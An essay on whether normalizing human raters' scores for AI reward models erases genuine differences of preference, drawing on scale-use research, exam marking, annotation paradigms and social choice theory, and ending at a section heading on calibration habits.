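# Does normalizing rater scales erase genuine differences in preference?

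## Two reasons a rater may give low scores

Developers improve AI chatbots partly by asking people, called raters or annotators, to score the chatbots' responses, for example from 1 to 10 or with a slider. Suppose two raters, Ruth and Omar, score the same responses, and Omar's score is always three points below Ruth's. Omar may like the responses as much as Ruth does but give lower numbers, or he may think the responses are worse. The scores are the same in both cases, and anyone combining them has to decide how to treat the three-point difference.

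Developers often use the scores to train a reward model, which predicts how good a response is, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. A rater's habits matter because no rater sees everything. If Omar mostly scored one chatbot and Ruth another, Omar's chatbot would look worse even if the two were equally good. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) point out this risk in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*. The usual remedy is normalization, any adjustment meant to put different raters' scores on a common scale. The simplest kind subtracts each rater's own average. *ReasonEdit* (2026), on the evaluation of image edits, describes a more elaborate method that converts each annotator's scores from 1 to 5 into percentiles of that annotator's own scores, averages them across annotators, and trains a reward model on the result.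 It also drops one annotator for "severe structural bias".

Gaps between raters can be large. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Human reviewers scored recordings of the interviews against a fixed rubric. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall index, and the same reviewer gave lower scores in all nine batches. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. Zhang and Esposito could allow for the gap when they tracked the agent over time, but they write that they cannot say which reviewer is "right" about the agent.

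### Scale use and valuation

Scale use is how a rater turns an opinion into a number. *How should we aggregate ratings?* (2024) gives the example of two people who both rate a film 9 but mean different things by it. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, who work on surveys of happiness and life satisfaction, describe each person's scale use with two quantities. A shift moves all of a person's answers up or down by the same amount, and a stretch spreads them out or squeezes them together. They have some evidence that these two quantities are enough. They asked about 3,350 people calibration questions, such as how dark a circle is, whose right answer should be the same for everyone. They found that each person's answers were, apart from error, close to a linear transformation of everybody else's.

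Valuation is how good or bad the rater takes a response to be, before any number comes into it. A rater's valuations can be low because the rater has a low opinion of chatbot responses in general, or because particular responses are not to the rater's taste. Say that Omar finds all chatbot prose glib, while a third rater, Ines, has nothing against it but cannot stand responses that open with a long disclaimer. Their scores might look like this:

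| Rater | Response 1 | Response 2 (disclaimer) | Response 3 | Response 4 (disclaimer) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Omar | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ines | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 5 |

Omar and Ines have the same average, three points below Ruth's. Researchers on exam marking would call both severe. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish define a severe rater as one who consistently gives lower scores than others, regardless of the quality of the response. This definition describes the rater's scores and leaves their cause open.

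### Why ratings alone cannot separate shift from opinion

A little algebra shows how much the scores can reveal. Write v_ij for rater j's valuation of response i, and split it into three parts:

v_ij = a_j + q_i + w_ij

Here q_i is the quality of the response that all raters see in it, a_j is the rater's general opinion of such responses, and w_ij is the rater's particular taste for or against this one. So that the parts do not overlap, let w_ij average zero over the responses each rater scores; whatever a rater thinks on average goes into a_j. The rater then turns the valuation into a score, y_ij:

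y_ij = b_j + s_j v_ij + e_ij

The shift is b_j and the stretch is s_j, a positive number. The last term, e_ij, is random error, such as a slip of the mouse or a bad morning. Putting the first equation into the second gives

y_ij = (b_j + s_j a_j) + s_j q_i + s_j w_ij + e_ij

Everything in the rater's scores that stays the same from one response to the next sits in the bracket. The shift and the general opinion appear there, added together, and nowhere else. Now take any number d, raise the rater's general opinion by d, and lower the shift by s_j d:

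(b_j − s_j d) + s_j (a_j + d) = b_j + s_j a_j

The bracket has not changed, so every response gets the same score as before. The two accounts of the rater therefore predict exactly the same data, and a statistical method that uses only the data cannot distinguish them.

If Ruth is the baseline, with a shift and a general opinion of zero, and all three raters have a stretch of 1, then Omar's bracket, the sum of his shift and general opinion, is −3. He may have a shift of −3 and the same opinion of the responses as Ruth, or no shift and an opinion three points lower. He may also have a shift of −5 and an opinion two points higher than Ruth's. Another thousand ratings from Omar would make the estimate of −3 more precise, and another hundred raters would show whether Omar or Ruth is unusual. Neither would show how much of the −3 is shift and how much is opinion. Separating them requires an assumption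 or information beyond ordinary ratings, such as answers to calibration questions. Models that estimate a severity for each rater, such as the many-facet Rasch model used in exam research, estimate the whole bracket.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fits a slope and an offset for each of 1,394 raters to convert a reward model's prediction into the score that rater would give. Compared with using one conversion for everybody, this cut the error in predicting unseen scores by 8.58%. Adjusting only the offsets cut it by 7.46%, so most of the gain came from them. The paper describes these differences between raters as calibration, but also names cultural differences in values as one plausible source. Better predictions can't show whether a rater dislikes chatbots or just tends to write small numbers, because the low scores are equally predictable in both cases.

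The stretch has a similar problem, which isn't visible in the equation because q_i has the same weight in everyone's valuation. Imagine a rater whose scores all lie between 4 and 6. This rater may squeeze the scale, or may care little about the difference between a good response and a poor one. If k_j is how much quality matters to rater j, and k_j q_i replaces q_i in the valuation, we can infer only the product s_j k_j from the scores. More generally, Benjamin and colleagues write that standardizing each person's answers, which means rescaling them to the same average and spread, "confounds scale-use heterogeneity with true response heterogeneity".

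### The trace that particular tastes leave

Particular taste is easier to detect, because it varies from response to response. Compare two scores by the same rater, for responses i and h:

y_ij − y_hj = s_j (q_i − q_h) + s_j (w_ij − w_hj) + (e_ij − e_hj)

The shift and the general opinion both cancel out. Ruth puts response 2 one point above response 3, and so does Omar, even though his scores are low. Ines puts response 2 five points below response 3. A shift could not produce that reversal, and neither could a stretch, which changes the size of a difference but never its direction, so the reversal must come from either taste or error.

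The gap between two raters' scores can also vary because one rater spreads scores over more of the scale. In that case, the gap widens or narrows steadily as the responses get better, even if the raters have the same taste. A difference in taste is more likely if the gap varies between responses of about the same quality, or if the raters rank two responses in opposite orders. Rating errors can also reverse a ranking, so one reversed pair is weak evidence. The same reversal on fifty responses with disclaimers would be hard to attribute to error.

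Even then, the scores do not show how strong the taste is, because s_j also multiplies w_ij. Ines marks disclaimers down by six points relative to Ruth. If she spreads her scores twice as widely as Ruth (s_j = 2), those six points represent a three-point difference in valuation. The scores also do not show whether Ines is an ordinary scorer who loathes disclaimers or a very harsh scorer who adores responses without them. They do show that, on average, Ruth scores the two kinds of response alike, while Ines scores those with a disclaimer far lower.

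Some well-known models assume that neither general opinion nor particular taste affects scores. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, consider a lenient reviewer whose scores always fall between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one whose scores stay between 0 and 0.4. They let each reviewer use the scale in almost any way, including ways much more complex than a shift and a stretch. But they assume that each item has a single true value, the same for all reviewers, and that a reviewer's score always rises with it. All reviewers must then rank the items alike, except for noise. This is reasonable for conference papers if one believes that every paper has a true merit. Applied to Ruth and Ines, it would treat their disagreement about disclaimers as noise.

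### Measuring quality and recording preference

Examiners who mark school essays face the same equation, but they don't need to separate the terms in the bracket. Exam boards assume that an essay has a quality and train markers to find it. Benton (2019), in *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?*, describes how this works in England. The principal examiner's mark counts as the correct one. Boards include scripts that senior examiners have already marked among those given to each marker, and compare the results. When an assistant examiner's mark differs, boards assume by default that the assistant is wrong, even if several assistants agree with one another.

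Under such rules, the only opinion that counts is the one the standard prescribes, so a marker who has learned the standard has a general opinion of zero. A marker who has not learned it makes an error, and so does a marker who uses low numbers. A candidate should not lose marks because the marker rarely gives sevens or thinks that young people can no longer write. The board wants to remove both parts of the bracket, so it can subtract their sum without knowing how much each part contributes.

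Exam marks can also be checked against outside evidence. Benton compared principal examiners' marks on 724 exam papers with the average marks of their assistants, to see which agreed better with the same candidates' results in other exams. The assistants' averages agreed slightly better, with a correlation of 0.793 against the principal examiners' 0.788 in science and mathematics, and 0.771 against 0.744 in a group that included the humanities. This is mild evidence against treating the principal examiner as infallible, but it supports the idea that candidates have a level of achievement that markers can judge correctly or incorrectly.

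The idea has limits even in schools. In *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019), Ofqual, the English exams regulator, acknowledges that an essay on the border between two descriptions could fairly get a 7 or an 8. Exam boards try to narrow the range of defensible marks with better marking instructions and training. Ofqual puts the average chance that a candidate receives the grade the principal examiner would have given at about 0.96 in mathematics, and between 0.55 and 0.6 in history and English. Many people who rate AI responses have had much less preparation. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish contrast the large, highly trained pools of exam raters with annotators whom companies hire through crowdsourcing sites or for temporary projects. These annotators' training gives less support to the assumption that a_j is zero.

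When the question is about preference, the assumption fails for a different reason, which training raters could not fix. Raj's 1,394 raters come from a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) and built from 1,500 people's conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, and encouraged conversations about values and controversial subjects, because they wanted to record where people differ. They acknowledge that such scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. A participant who rates every answer about abortion near "Terrible", because they believe a machine should not advise on the subject, has answered the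 question correctly. Setting a_j to zero for everyone assumes that all participants think equally well of the responses on average, when the scores might have shown whether they do.

Particular taste can likewise count as error or as genuine preference, depending on the tradition. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), from the exam tradition, has a term for how a rater departs from their usual severity on one examinee's work, and calls it a "systematic bias". The more these departures vary, the lower the rater's measured consistency. By that measure Ines is inconsistent, even though she applies the same rule about disclaimers every time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) observes that standard reward modelling also treats differing feedback as noisy estimates of one true preference, although on many subjective tasks the disagreement is reproducible and reflects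 legitimate differences in interpretation.

Differences that remain after removing scale use may not be preferences worth keeping. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. These two annotators will consistently disagree about particular responses, and their disagreement will look like a difference in taste. Ghafouri and colleagues see it as a fault in the question, since the annotators used the same word to judge different things. They would fix the question before treating the answers as a conflict of values.

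A single rating form can include both questions of fact and questions of opinion. In Zhang and Esposito's study, the two reviewers agreed on whether the video had frozen, which is a matter of fact. On latency, where they had to judge how long a pause is too long, the stricter reviewer scored 1.40 standard deviations below the other. The reviewer who was stricter on the overall index was more lenient about critical failures, flagging them in 2.0% of recordings, compared with the other's 5.0%. The right length for a pause is a matter of opinion until the firm sets a limit. After that, scores that reflect a reviewer's own patience with pauses instead of the limit are errors to correct.

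## Deciding which comparisons between raters the ratings must support

The choice of correction for a rater like Omar, who scores three points below everyone else, depends on whether the developer asked him to apply someone else's standard or give his own opinion, and on how the developer will use the scores. Some uses require comparing Omar's opinion with Ruth's, while others give the same result whatever the reason for his low scores.

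### Applying a standard or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines, from descriptive annotation, in which they report their own beliefs. A social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how people differ about hate speech needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues think both are legitimate, but they complain that most dataset creators choose neither and end up with labels that can't serve as a survey of beliefs and don't reflect any one belief consistently.

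In an experiment to test how much the instructions matter, 60 annotators, randomly divided into three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and had to say whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but received only a short definition.

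| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and is 1 when everyone agrees. Members of the control group knew that there were supposed to be criteria, yet they disagreed as much as the people who reported their feelings, and the two groups showed no systematic difference in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that the control group mostly fell back on their own views. A developer who gives raters one paragraph about helpfulness may likewise be wrong to treat every departure from the average as an error. The experiment was small and used yes-or-no labels, so it doesn't show that guidelines would work equally well for scores from 1 to 10.

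If the developer does have a detailed standard, a consistently low rater has either misapplied it or run into a case it doesn't cover. Removing the whole three-point difference, as an exam board would, is justified only if the rater misapplied the standard. Suppose Omar scores low because the guidelines don't say how to treat an answer that is correct but curt. Ruth forgives curtness and Omar doesn't, and both readings are permissible. Removing the difference would implicitly make Ruth's reading the rule, when the developer should have decided the matter and written it down. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item, which would make it easier to tell misapplied guidelines from missing ones.

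With descriptive annotation, the developer may remove the effect of Omar's scale use but should not remove his opinion. Dropping him is worse, because it changes the sample. Röttger and colleagues point out that a representative picture of beliefs about a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators, and that few datasets have nearly that many. One toxicity study they cite had 641 annotators but only 15 examples. Low agreement with the others also should not count against a descriptive rater, since it may only show that the task is subjective. It may also show carelessness, and the developer cannot tell which from the choice of paradigm.

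Descriptive raters can have more than one role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) considers why designers should follow annotators at all in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgments. Annotators may act as an extension of the designers and carry out their wishes. They may supply evidence, which gives designers reasons to believe something. Or they may have authority, so that their judgments directly give designers reasons to act, much as a randomly chosen assembly of citizens might have some authority to decide for the population.

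If Omar's scores are evidence of what users will like, a developer may normalize them as long as the predictions improve. If Omar instead has authority, normalizing his scores is closer to altering a ballot. Better predictions would not justify it, but a rule that gives every rater the same influence might.

### What a sum, a minimum and a vote require

A developer who wants raters' own views still has to combine them. Halpern and Micha (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that combining them is a statistical problem only if annotators are interchangeable. When annotators inherently disagree, training a reward model on their answers is a form of preference aggregation, which economists and philosophers have studied for decades as social choice.

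The central result is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He proved that no rule can meet all five of these conditions: it works for any set of rankings, always produces a consistent order, follows unanimous preferences, ranks two options only by how people rank those two, and makes nobody a dictator. He assumed that the rankings contain no information about how strongly anyone feels or how one person's feelings compare with another's. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, noted that economists had concentrated on cases where people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all, and set out to analyze the cases in between.

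Sen's method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents it, starts from numbers that stand for each person's welfare under each option. One then asks which changes to the numbers would leave their meaning intact, in the way that a change from inches to centimetres leaves a length intact:

- If each person's numbers can change in any way that preserves their order, the numbers are ordinal. They tell us how each person ranks the options and nothing else.
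- If each person's numbers can have their own shift and their own stretch, we can compare differences within one person, but nothing between people.
- If each person can have a separate shift but everyone must have the same stretch, we can also say that a change matters more to one person than to another. This is unit comparability.
- If everyone's numbers must go through the same order-preserving change, we can say that one person is better off than another, though not by how much. This is level comparability.

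A rule for choosing between options must then give the same answer for any two sets of numbers that mean the same thing. Otherwise, the choice depends on information the numbers do not contain. Sen showed that knowing the differences between each person's own ratings is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem. Some comparison between people is also necessary, and either kind suffices.

Take three raters who score two responses:

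| Rater | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 9 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 |
| Cleo | 8 | 7 |
| Sum | 19 | 20 |
| Lowest score | 5 | 4 |

Adding the scores selects B. Choosing the response with the highest minimum score, a rule that favours the worst-off person, selects A. An approval threshold of 5 also selects A, since all three raters give A at least 5 and only two give B that much. Majority rule selects A too, because Ben and Cleo prefer it.

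Now suppose that the developer decides Ben is severe and adds a constant c to both of his scores. The difference between the sums is

(19 + c) − (20 + c) = 19 − 20 = −1

so B wins for any c whatever. The worst-off rule compares the smallest of 6, 5 + c and 8 with the smallest of 9, 4 + c and 7. With c = 0 that is 5 against 4, and A wins. With c = 3 it is 6 against 7, and B wins. The same correction also turns A's victory under the threshold into a tie, as every score is now at least 5.

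The next table extends this to other changes. "Same" means the change can never affect the choice, as long as everyone scores every option and the approval threshold stays at a fixed number.

| Change to the scores | Sum | Worst-off rule | Approval threshold | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same constant to everyone's | Same | Same | Can change | Same |
| Add a different constant to each person's | Same | Can change | Can change | Same |
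| Multiply everyone's by the same positive number | Same | Same | Can change | Same |
| Multiply each person's by a different positive number | Can change | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Put everyone's through the same order-preserving change | Can change | Same | Can change | Same |
| Put each person's through a different order-preserving change that leaves the threshold where it is | Can change | Can change | Same | Same |
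| Put each person's through any order-preserving change | Can change | Can change | Can change | Same |

Anyone who only wants the response with the highest total, as in the second row, doesn't need to know why Omar scores low. If all raters scored the same responses, his three points cancel out and need no correction. If Omar scored only one chatbot's responses, the three points count against that chatbot, and the developer should correct for them. The cause still doesn't matter, because the three points would have cancelled if he had scored both chatbots, whether they come from using small numbers or from a low opinion of chatbots in general. To make the correction, the developer needs a good estimate of the gap, from responses that Omar and others both scored.

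A developer who wants to know whether any group of users finds the chatbot unacceptable must be more careful, because the answer depends on users' levels of satisfaction. If Omar really is dissatisfied, adding three points to his ratings makes him look as content as Ruth, and the data no longer show who is worst off. But if he just tends to give low numbers, he will look dissatisfied when he isn't unless his ratings are adjusted.

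When scores are summed, differences in how widely raters spread them can change the winner. If we halve Ana's scores, on the theory that she spreads them twice as widely as the others, the totals become 16 for A and 15.5 for B, so A wins instead of B. Often a developer will know something about a rater's spread without knowing it exactly, and Sen's idea of partial comparability fits this situation. We can be sure that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without having an exact exchange rate between his feelings and theirs. Under partial comparability, we allow a range of rates and accept a ranking only if it holds throughout the range. In the example, if Ana's scores have weight a and the others' have weight 1, B leads by 3a − 2, so B wins whenever a is above two thirds. Evidence that a lies between 0.8 and 1.2 would be enough to choose B, but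 a range from 0.5 to 2 would not settle the choice.

Majority rule avoids all these problems, but it counts Ben's one-point preference for A as equal to Ana's three-point preference for B. With three or more options, it can also produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An approval threshold seems a reasonable compromise, especially if raters say directly whether a response is acceptable, but "acceptable" then has to mean the same thing to all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a common meaning as the key challenge for any voting method that uses grades, including Balinski and Laraki's proposal to give each option its median grade.

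### Whether there is a fact to discover

So far I have assumed that a developer can get comparisons between people right or wrong. Many economists have denied this. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that introspection shows each of us only our own mind, and concluded, "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people" (quoted in List (2002), *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*). Stanley Jevons had earlier argued that one mind might feel everything a thousand times as strongly as another, and that nobody could ever discover this if the ratio were the same for all feelings. The stretch in the scoring equation raises the same problem, because caring more and using less of the scale can offset each other exactly.

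John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that this standard is too strict. He wrote that if two people have similar preferences and react to things in similar ways, supposing a hidden difference between them is a "completely gratuitous hypothesis", and sound science would assign them the same utilities. A sceptic can answer that science gives no reason to assign them comparable utilities at all.

List argues that choices alone, including choices between gambles, cannot establish comparisons between people. Adding smiles, heartbeats or brain activity helps only if we also assume that the same reaction indicates the same utility in everyone, and no further observation of the same kind can prove that. List still does not rule out comparisons, and he draws a parallel with translation. According to the philosopher W. V. Quine, a foreigner's behaviour never determines a unique translation of his words, but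 conventions let people translate anyway. We could likewise agree to treat a state of deprivation as equally bad for everyone and a state of saturation as equally good, and compare people on that basis.

Others have looked for a common unit. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking raters how much they would pay for a response, since money has the same scale for everyone. But a rich rater may offer more than a poorer one for an improvement that matters less to the rich rater. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* defends the economist Francis Edgeworth's older proposal to use the smallest difference a person can notice as that person's unit. This difference is at least observable, but a person who notices finer differences between responses may not care more about them.

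Using the calibration questions from the previous section requires a similar assumption. If Omar and Ruth give different numbers to the same dark circle, that is good evidence that they use the scale differently for circles. Correcting their chatbot ratings on that basis assumes that they differ in the same way when they rate chatbots. Even if they do, the correction only establishes what Omar means by a 5. It doesn't answer Robbins's question, because two people who mean the same thing by a 5 could still differ in how much a bad response bothers them. That difference may not matter if the ratings are judgments of quality, but it does if the developer adds them up and treats the total as a measure of welfare.

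Harsanyi also suggested that we compare people by imagining ourselves in their place. Would you rather be Ruth, with her tastes, reading response A, or Omar, with his tastes, reading response B? Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, trace this tradition to a paper Harsanyi published in 1953. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, asks whose preference should settle the matter. An onlooker might prefer to be Omar because they admire his character, which has nothing to do with who is better off. And if they prefer to be Omar because he seems better off, their preference already depends on the comparison and can't be its basis. Greaves and Lederman find such preferences less mysterious than critics had supposed, but they too doubt that the preferences can supply the comparisons.

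Hausman believes that if we can compare how well different people's preferences are satisfied, there is exactly one correct way to do it, which is to give everyone's worst option the value 0 and everyone's best option the value 1. He bases this on what it means to satisfy a preference, not on fairness. If two people, Jill and Ira, each get their worst option, neither has any preference satisfied, so Jill's preferences cannot be less satisfied than Ira's. A claim that Jill is still worse off must be about something else, such as suffering. The zero-one rule requires preferences to have a strength as well as an order, and also a top and a bottom, which few real people's preferences may have.

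Hausman thinks the zero-one rule gives morally unacceptable results, and that this is a reason to stop identifying welfare with the satisfaction of preferences. A person of modest tastes may reach the top of the scale with cheap food while another needs caviar, and it is far from clear that the two are then equally well off. In a critical note on Hausman's article, Weintraub argues that Hausman fails to show that the rule is the only possible comparison, and that if unacceptable comparisons were enough to reject a theory of welfare, we would have to reject other plausible theories too.

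Even if Hausman is right, his argument does not support the common practice of rescaling a rater's lowest score in a dataset to 0 and the highest to 1. His scale runs from the worst to the best thing a person has ever conceived of, and he explicitly distinguishes it from one that covers only the options at hand. Twenty competent answers to cooking questions would not include anything close to either end of his scale.

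### Normalization as equal say

Normalization can also be defended as a rule about influence, like "one person, one vote", without claiming that it uncovers anything about people's minds. Dhillon and Mertens gave such a rule a formal foundation in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). They showed that weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, applied to preferences over gambles, single out the method of rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them up. The arithmetic is the same as Hausman's zero-one rule followed by a sum, but the justification comes from the conditions on the collective choice.

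Sen had already questioned in 1970 whether setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best option to 1 is especially fair. One could just as well set the worst option to 0 and make the values of all the options add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, accept that there are many possible methods but deny that the choice between them is arbitrary. They mostly discuss how a person who is unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories, but hold that the same arguments bear on comparisons between people. In their view, a good method should give each theory or person an equal say.

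Equal say should give the same influence to two raters whose scores are mirror images, such as one who thinks nearly all responses are good and a few are terrible, and another who thinks nearly all are bad and a few are wonderful. Sen's alternative gives one of them more influence. The zero-one method treats these two equally, but it can still give other raters unequal influence. Suppose two raters score ten responses from 0 to 100. The first gives five responses 0 and five 100, and the second gives one response 0, one 100 and the other eight 50. Both already use the whole range, so the zero-one method doesn't change their scores. But the standard deviation is 50 for the first rater's scores and about 22 for the second's. The first rater separates two responses by the full 100 points in 25 of the 45 possible pairs, and the second does so in only one, so the first has much more influence on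 the sum of their scores.

In the paper's example, Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad things can be, and 1% confident in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer at her door asks where her family is. The zero-one method treats a lie under the second theory as being as bad as ten billion lives of agony under the first, so it requires Sophie to tell the truth.

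Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to equalize the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. They have two arguments, and both are simple enough to sketch. For the first, treat a person's values for n options as a point in n-dimensional space, v = (v₁, …, vₙ). A person who is indifferent between all the options lies on the line where all the coordinates are equal, and has no influence on a sum's choice. So we might measure a person's say by the distance to that line. The nearest point on it has every coordinate equal to the person's mean value, m, and the distance is

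√[(v₁ − m)² + … + (vₙ − m)²]

For a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distance means equal variance. The argument depends on using ordinary Euclidean distance. Measuring distance by the largest single coordinate equalizes the range instead, which gives the zero-one method. Measuring it by the sum of absolute differences equalizes the average distance from the median.

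The second argument measures a person's say in a decision by how much they would gain from slightly more weight in it. If two options differ in value by D for this person, a little extra weight changes the outcome only when the contest is very close, and the chance that it does so is roughly proportional to D. When it does, the person gains D. The expected gain is thus proportional to D², and the average of D² over pairs of options is twice the variance. If we count only the chance of changing the outcome, we should equalize the average of D instead. The paper holds that the size of the gain should count too, and so arrives at the variance again. I find its case against the zero-one method stronger than its case for equalizing variance, since each derivation leads to a different method if one assumption is changed.

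Equal say also depends on which options one measures the variance over. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call a method narrow if it normalizes separately within each decision, and broad if it normalizes once across all the decisions a person might face. Narrow methods can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. They also treat every decision as equally important to everyone. Rescaling each rater's scores separately for each prompt would be narrow, so a rater who cares a lot about answers on abortion and hardly at all about recipes would have the same influence on both. Rescaling once over all of a rater's scores gives them more influence on the topics they care more about, but this works only if the scores cover a fair sample of topics.

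### The rater who hardly cares

The usual objection to giving raters equal say is that some people care more than others. If Paul would slightly prefer a chatbot that jokes about religion and Nadia would find it deeply insulting, her preference should arguably count for more. With only two options, any method that equalizes the spread of raters' scores turns the sum into a majority vote. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a case in which 70% of users gain 1 unit from an option and 30% lose M units. The option lowers average utility if M exceeds 7/3, and siding with the majority does more harm as M grows. The paper takes average utility as the proper target and cites another result by Harsanyi in support. In outline, if individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, social value must be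 a weighted sum of individual utilities. This supports adding utilities but doesn't settle the dispute over how much weight each person's should get.

Normalizing over a broad set of each rater's scores partly answers the objection. If Nadia is mild about most things and furious about this one, her fury still shows after normalization because it is large compared with the rest of her scores. But if someone cares more than others about everything, normalization removes that difference.

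Defenders of normalization can add that leaving the scores as they are gives the most influence to whoever spreads them most widely, and ratings alone can't show whether that person cares more or just likes the ends of the slider. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, note that users of online rating systems may give extreme scores to gain influence. Equalizing variance removes the benefit of exaggerating every score in proportion, but raters can still gain by scoring most responses alike and saving the extremes for the one that matters to them. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports a general result that any normalization that respects unanimous preferences is vulnerable to lying unless it makes one person a dictator.

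Even if the objection is right that some people care a thousand times as much as others, and we could measure this, we might still think it unfair for one person's intense feelings to outweigh a whole population's. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord allow for this view when they distinguish the claim that people's utilities have equal variance from the claim that we ought to treat them as if they did when making a joint decision. Elections work this way, and few people think voters with stronger feelings should have more votes.

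I think this is a good defence when the ratings are meant to give people a voice, for instance in choosing a chatbot's tone. It is much weaker when they are meant to reveal harm. If a response causes a few people serious distress and mildly amuses everyone else, the developer needs to know the size of that difference, and equal say is designed to limit its effect.

Equal say is also hard to apply to raters who are nearly indifferent. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord leave a completely indifferent rater's values alone, and those values can't affect the choice. But if a rater's scores vary between 50 and 52 on a slider, mainly because of imprecise mouse movements, rescaling gives them the same variance as everyone else's and amplifies mostly error. Before giving such a rater an equal say, it would be sensible to have them score some of the same responses again and see whether the two-point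 differences recur.

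## Collecting ratings against a shared standard

To find out why Omar's scores are low, a developer can ask him to score an anchor, which is an item that he and the other raters have no reason to disagree about. If he gives the anchor a low score too, he probably uses low numbers in general.

All raters must perceive an anchor alike, or their answers will differ for reasons unrelated to the scale. They must also turn their view of it into a number in the same way as they do for chatbot responses. Anchors are hard to choose mostly because these two conditions conflict. A grey circle easily meets the first, but someone who gives circles low numbers may not give prose low numbers. A sample chatbot response is much closer to the real task, but some raters will like it more than others.

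### How anchors separate scale use from opinion

Suppose raters use a slider from 0 to 100 and score three anchors, which receive 30, 50 and 70 on average. Omar gives them 15, 30 and 45. His scores fit a straight line:

Omar's score = 0.75 × (average rater's score) − 7.5

The 0.75 is his stretch, and the −7.5 is his shift, measured at the bottom of the scale. We can turn the equation around to translate his other scores:

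average rater's score = (Omar's score + 7.5) / 0.75

Suppose Omar gives a batch of chatbot responses an average of 30, which corresponds to (30 + 7.5) / 0.75 = 50 on the average rater's scale. Ruth, who scores the anchors exactly as the average rater does, gives the same batch an average of 70. Translation reduces the gap between them from 40 points to 20, and those 20 points are a difference of opinion. Subtracting each rater's own average would have removed the whole gap, including that difference.

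Benjamin and colleagues use the average rater's scale as the reference because they can estimate it more precisely than any single person's, not because it is more correct. If people's scales are linearly related, choosing a different person as the reference changes the units but not the relative size of the differences.

### What calibration questions revealed about scale use

Benjamin and colleagues ran their survey in 2022 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 5,970 Americans who completed it, 3,358 answered the main demographic questions and passed strict quality checks. They rated 33 aspects of their own lives and answered 18 calibration questions, all on the same slider, which ran from "Lowest level possible" to "Highest level possible".

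Nine of the questions were visual and asked how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was, or how large a region was on an imaginary continent. The survey avoided anything with a natural unit, such as the percentage of a circle that is shaded, and anything that sounds good or bad. The other nine were vignettes, short descriptions of a situation in "your" life, about memory, access to information, or crime. The questions came in sets of three, with a low, a medium and a high level. No level was extreme, so respondents had room to answer higher or lower.

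People differed a lot in how they used the slider. Near 60, the standard deviation of the shift was about 8 points. The stretch was between 0.4 and 1.6 for 95% of people. If the average respondent would rate something 90, a person with no shift and a stretch of 0.4 would rate it 72, while a person with no shift and a stretch of 1.6 would rate it at the top of the slider.

Omar's three-point gap on a scale from 1 to 10 corresponds to 33 points on the slider, which is more than four standard deviations of the shift. If chatbot raters resembled these respondents, a general habit of using low numbers would rarely produce such a large gap. But a paid rater who has spent months on one kind of task may have habits that a survey respondent lacks, so the comparison is only a reason to look further.

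#### Habits that carry over between subjects

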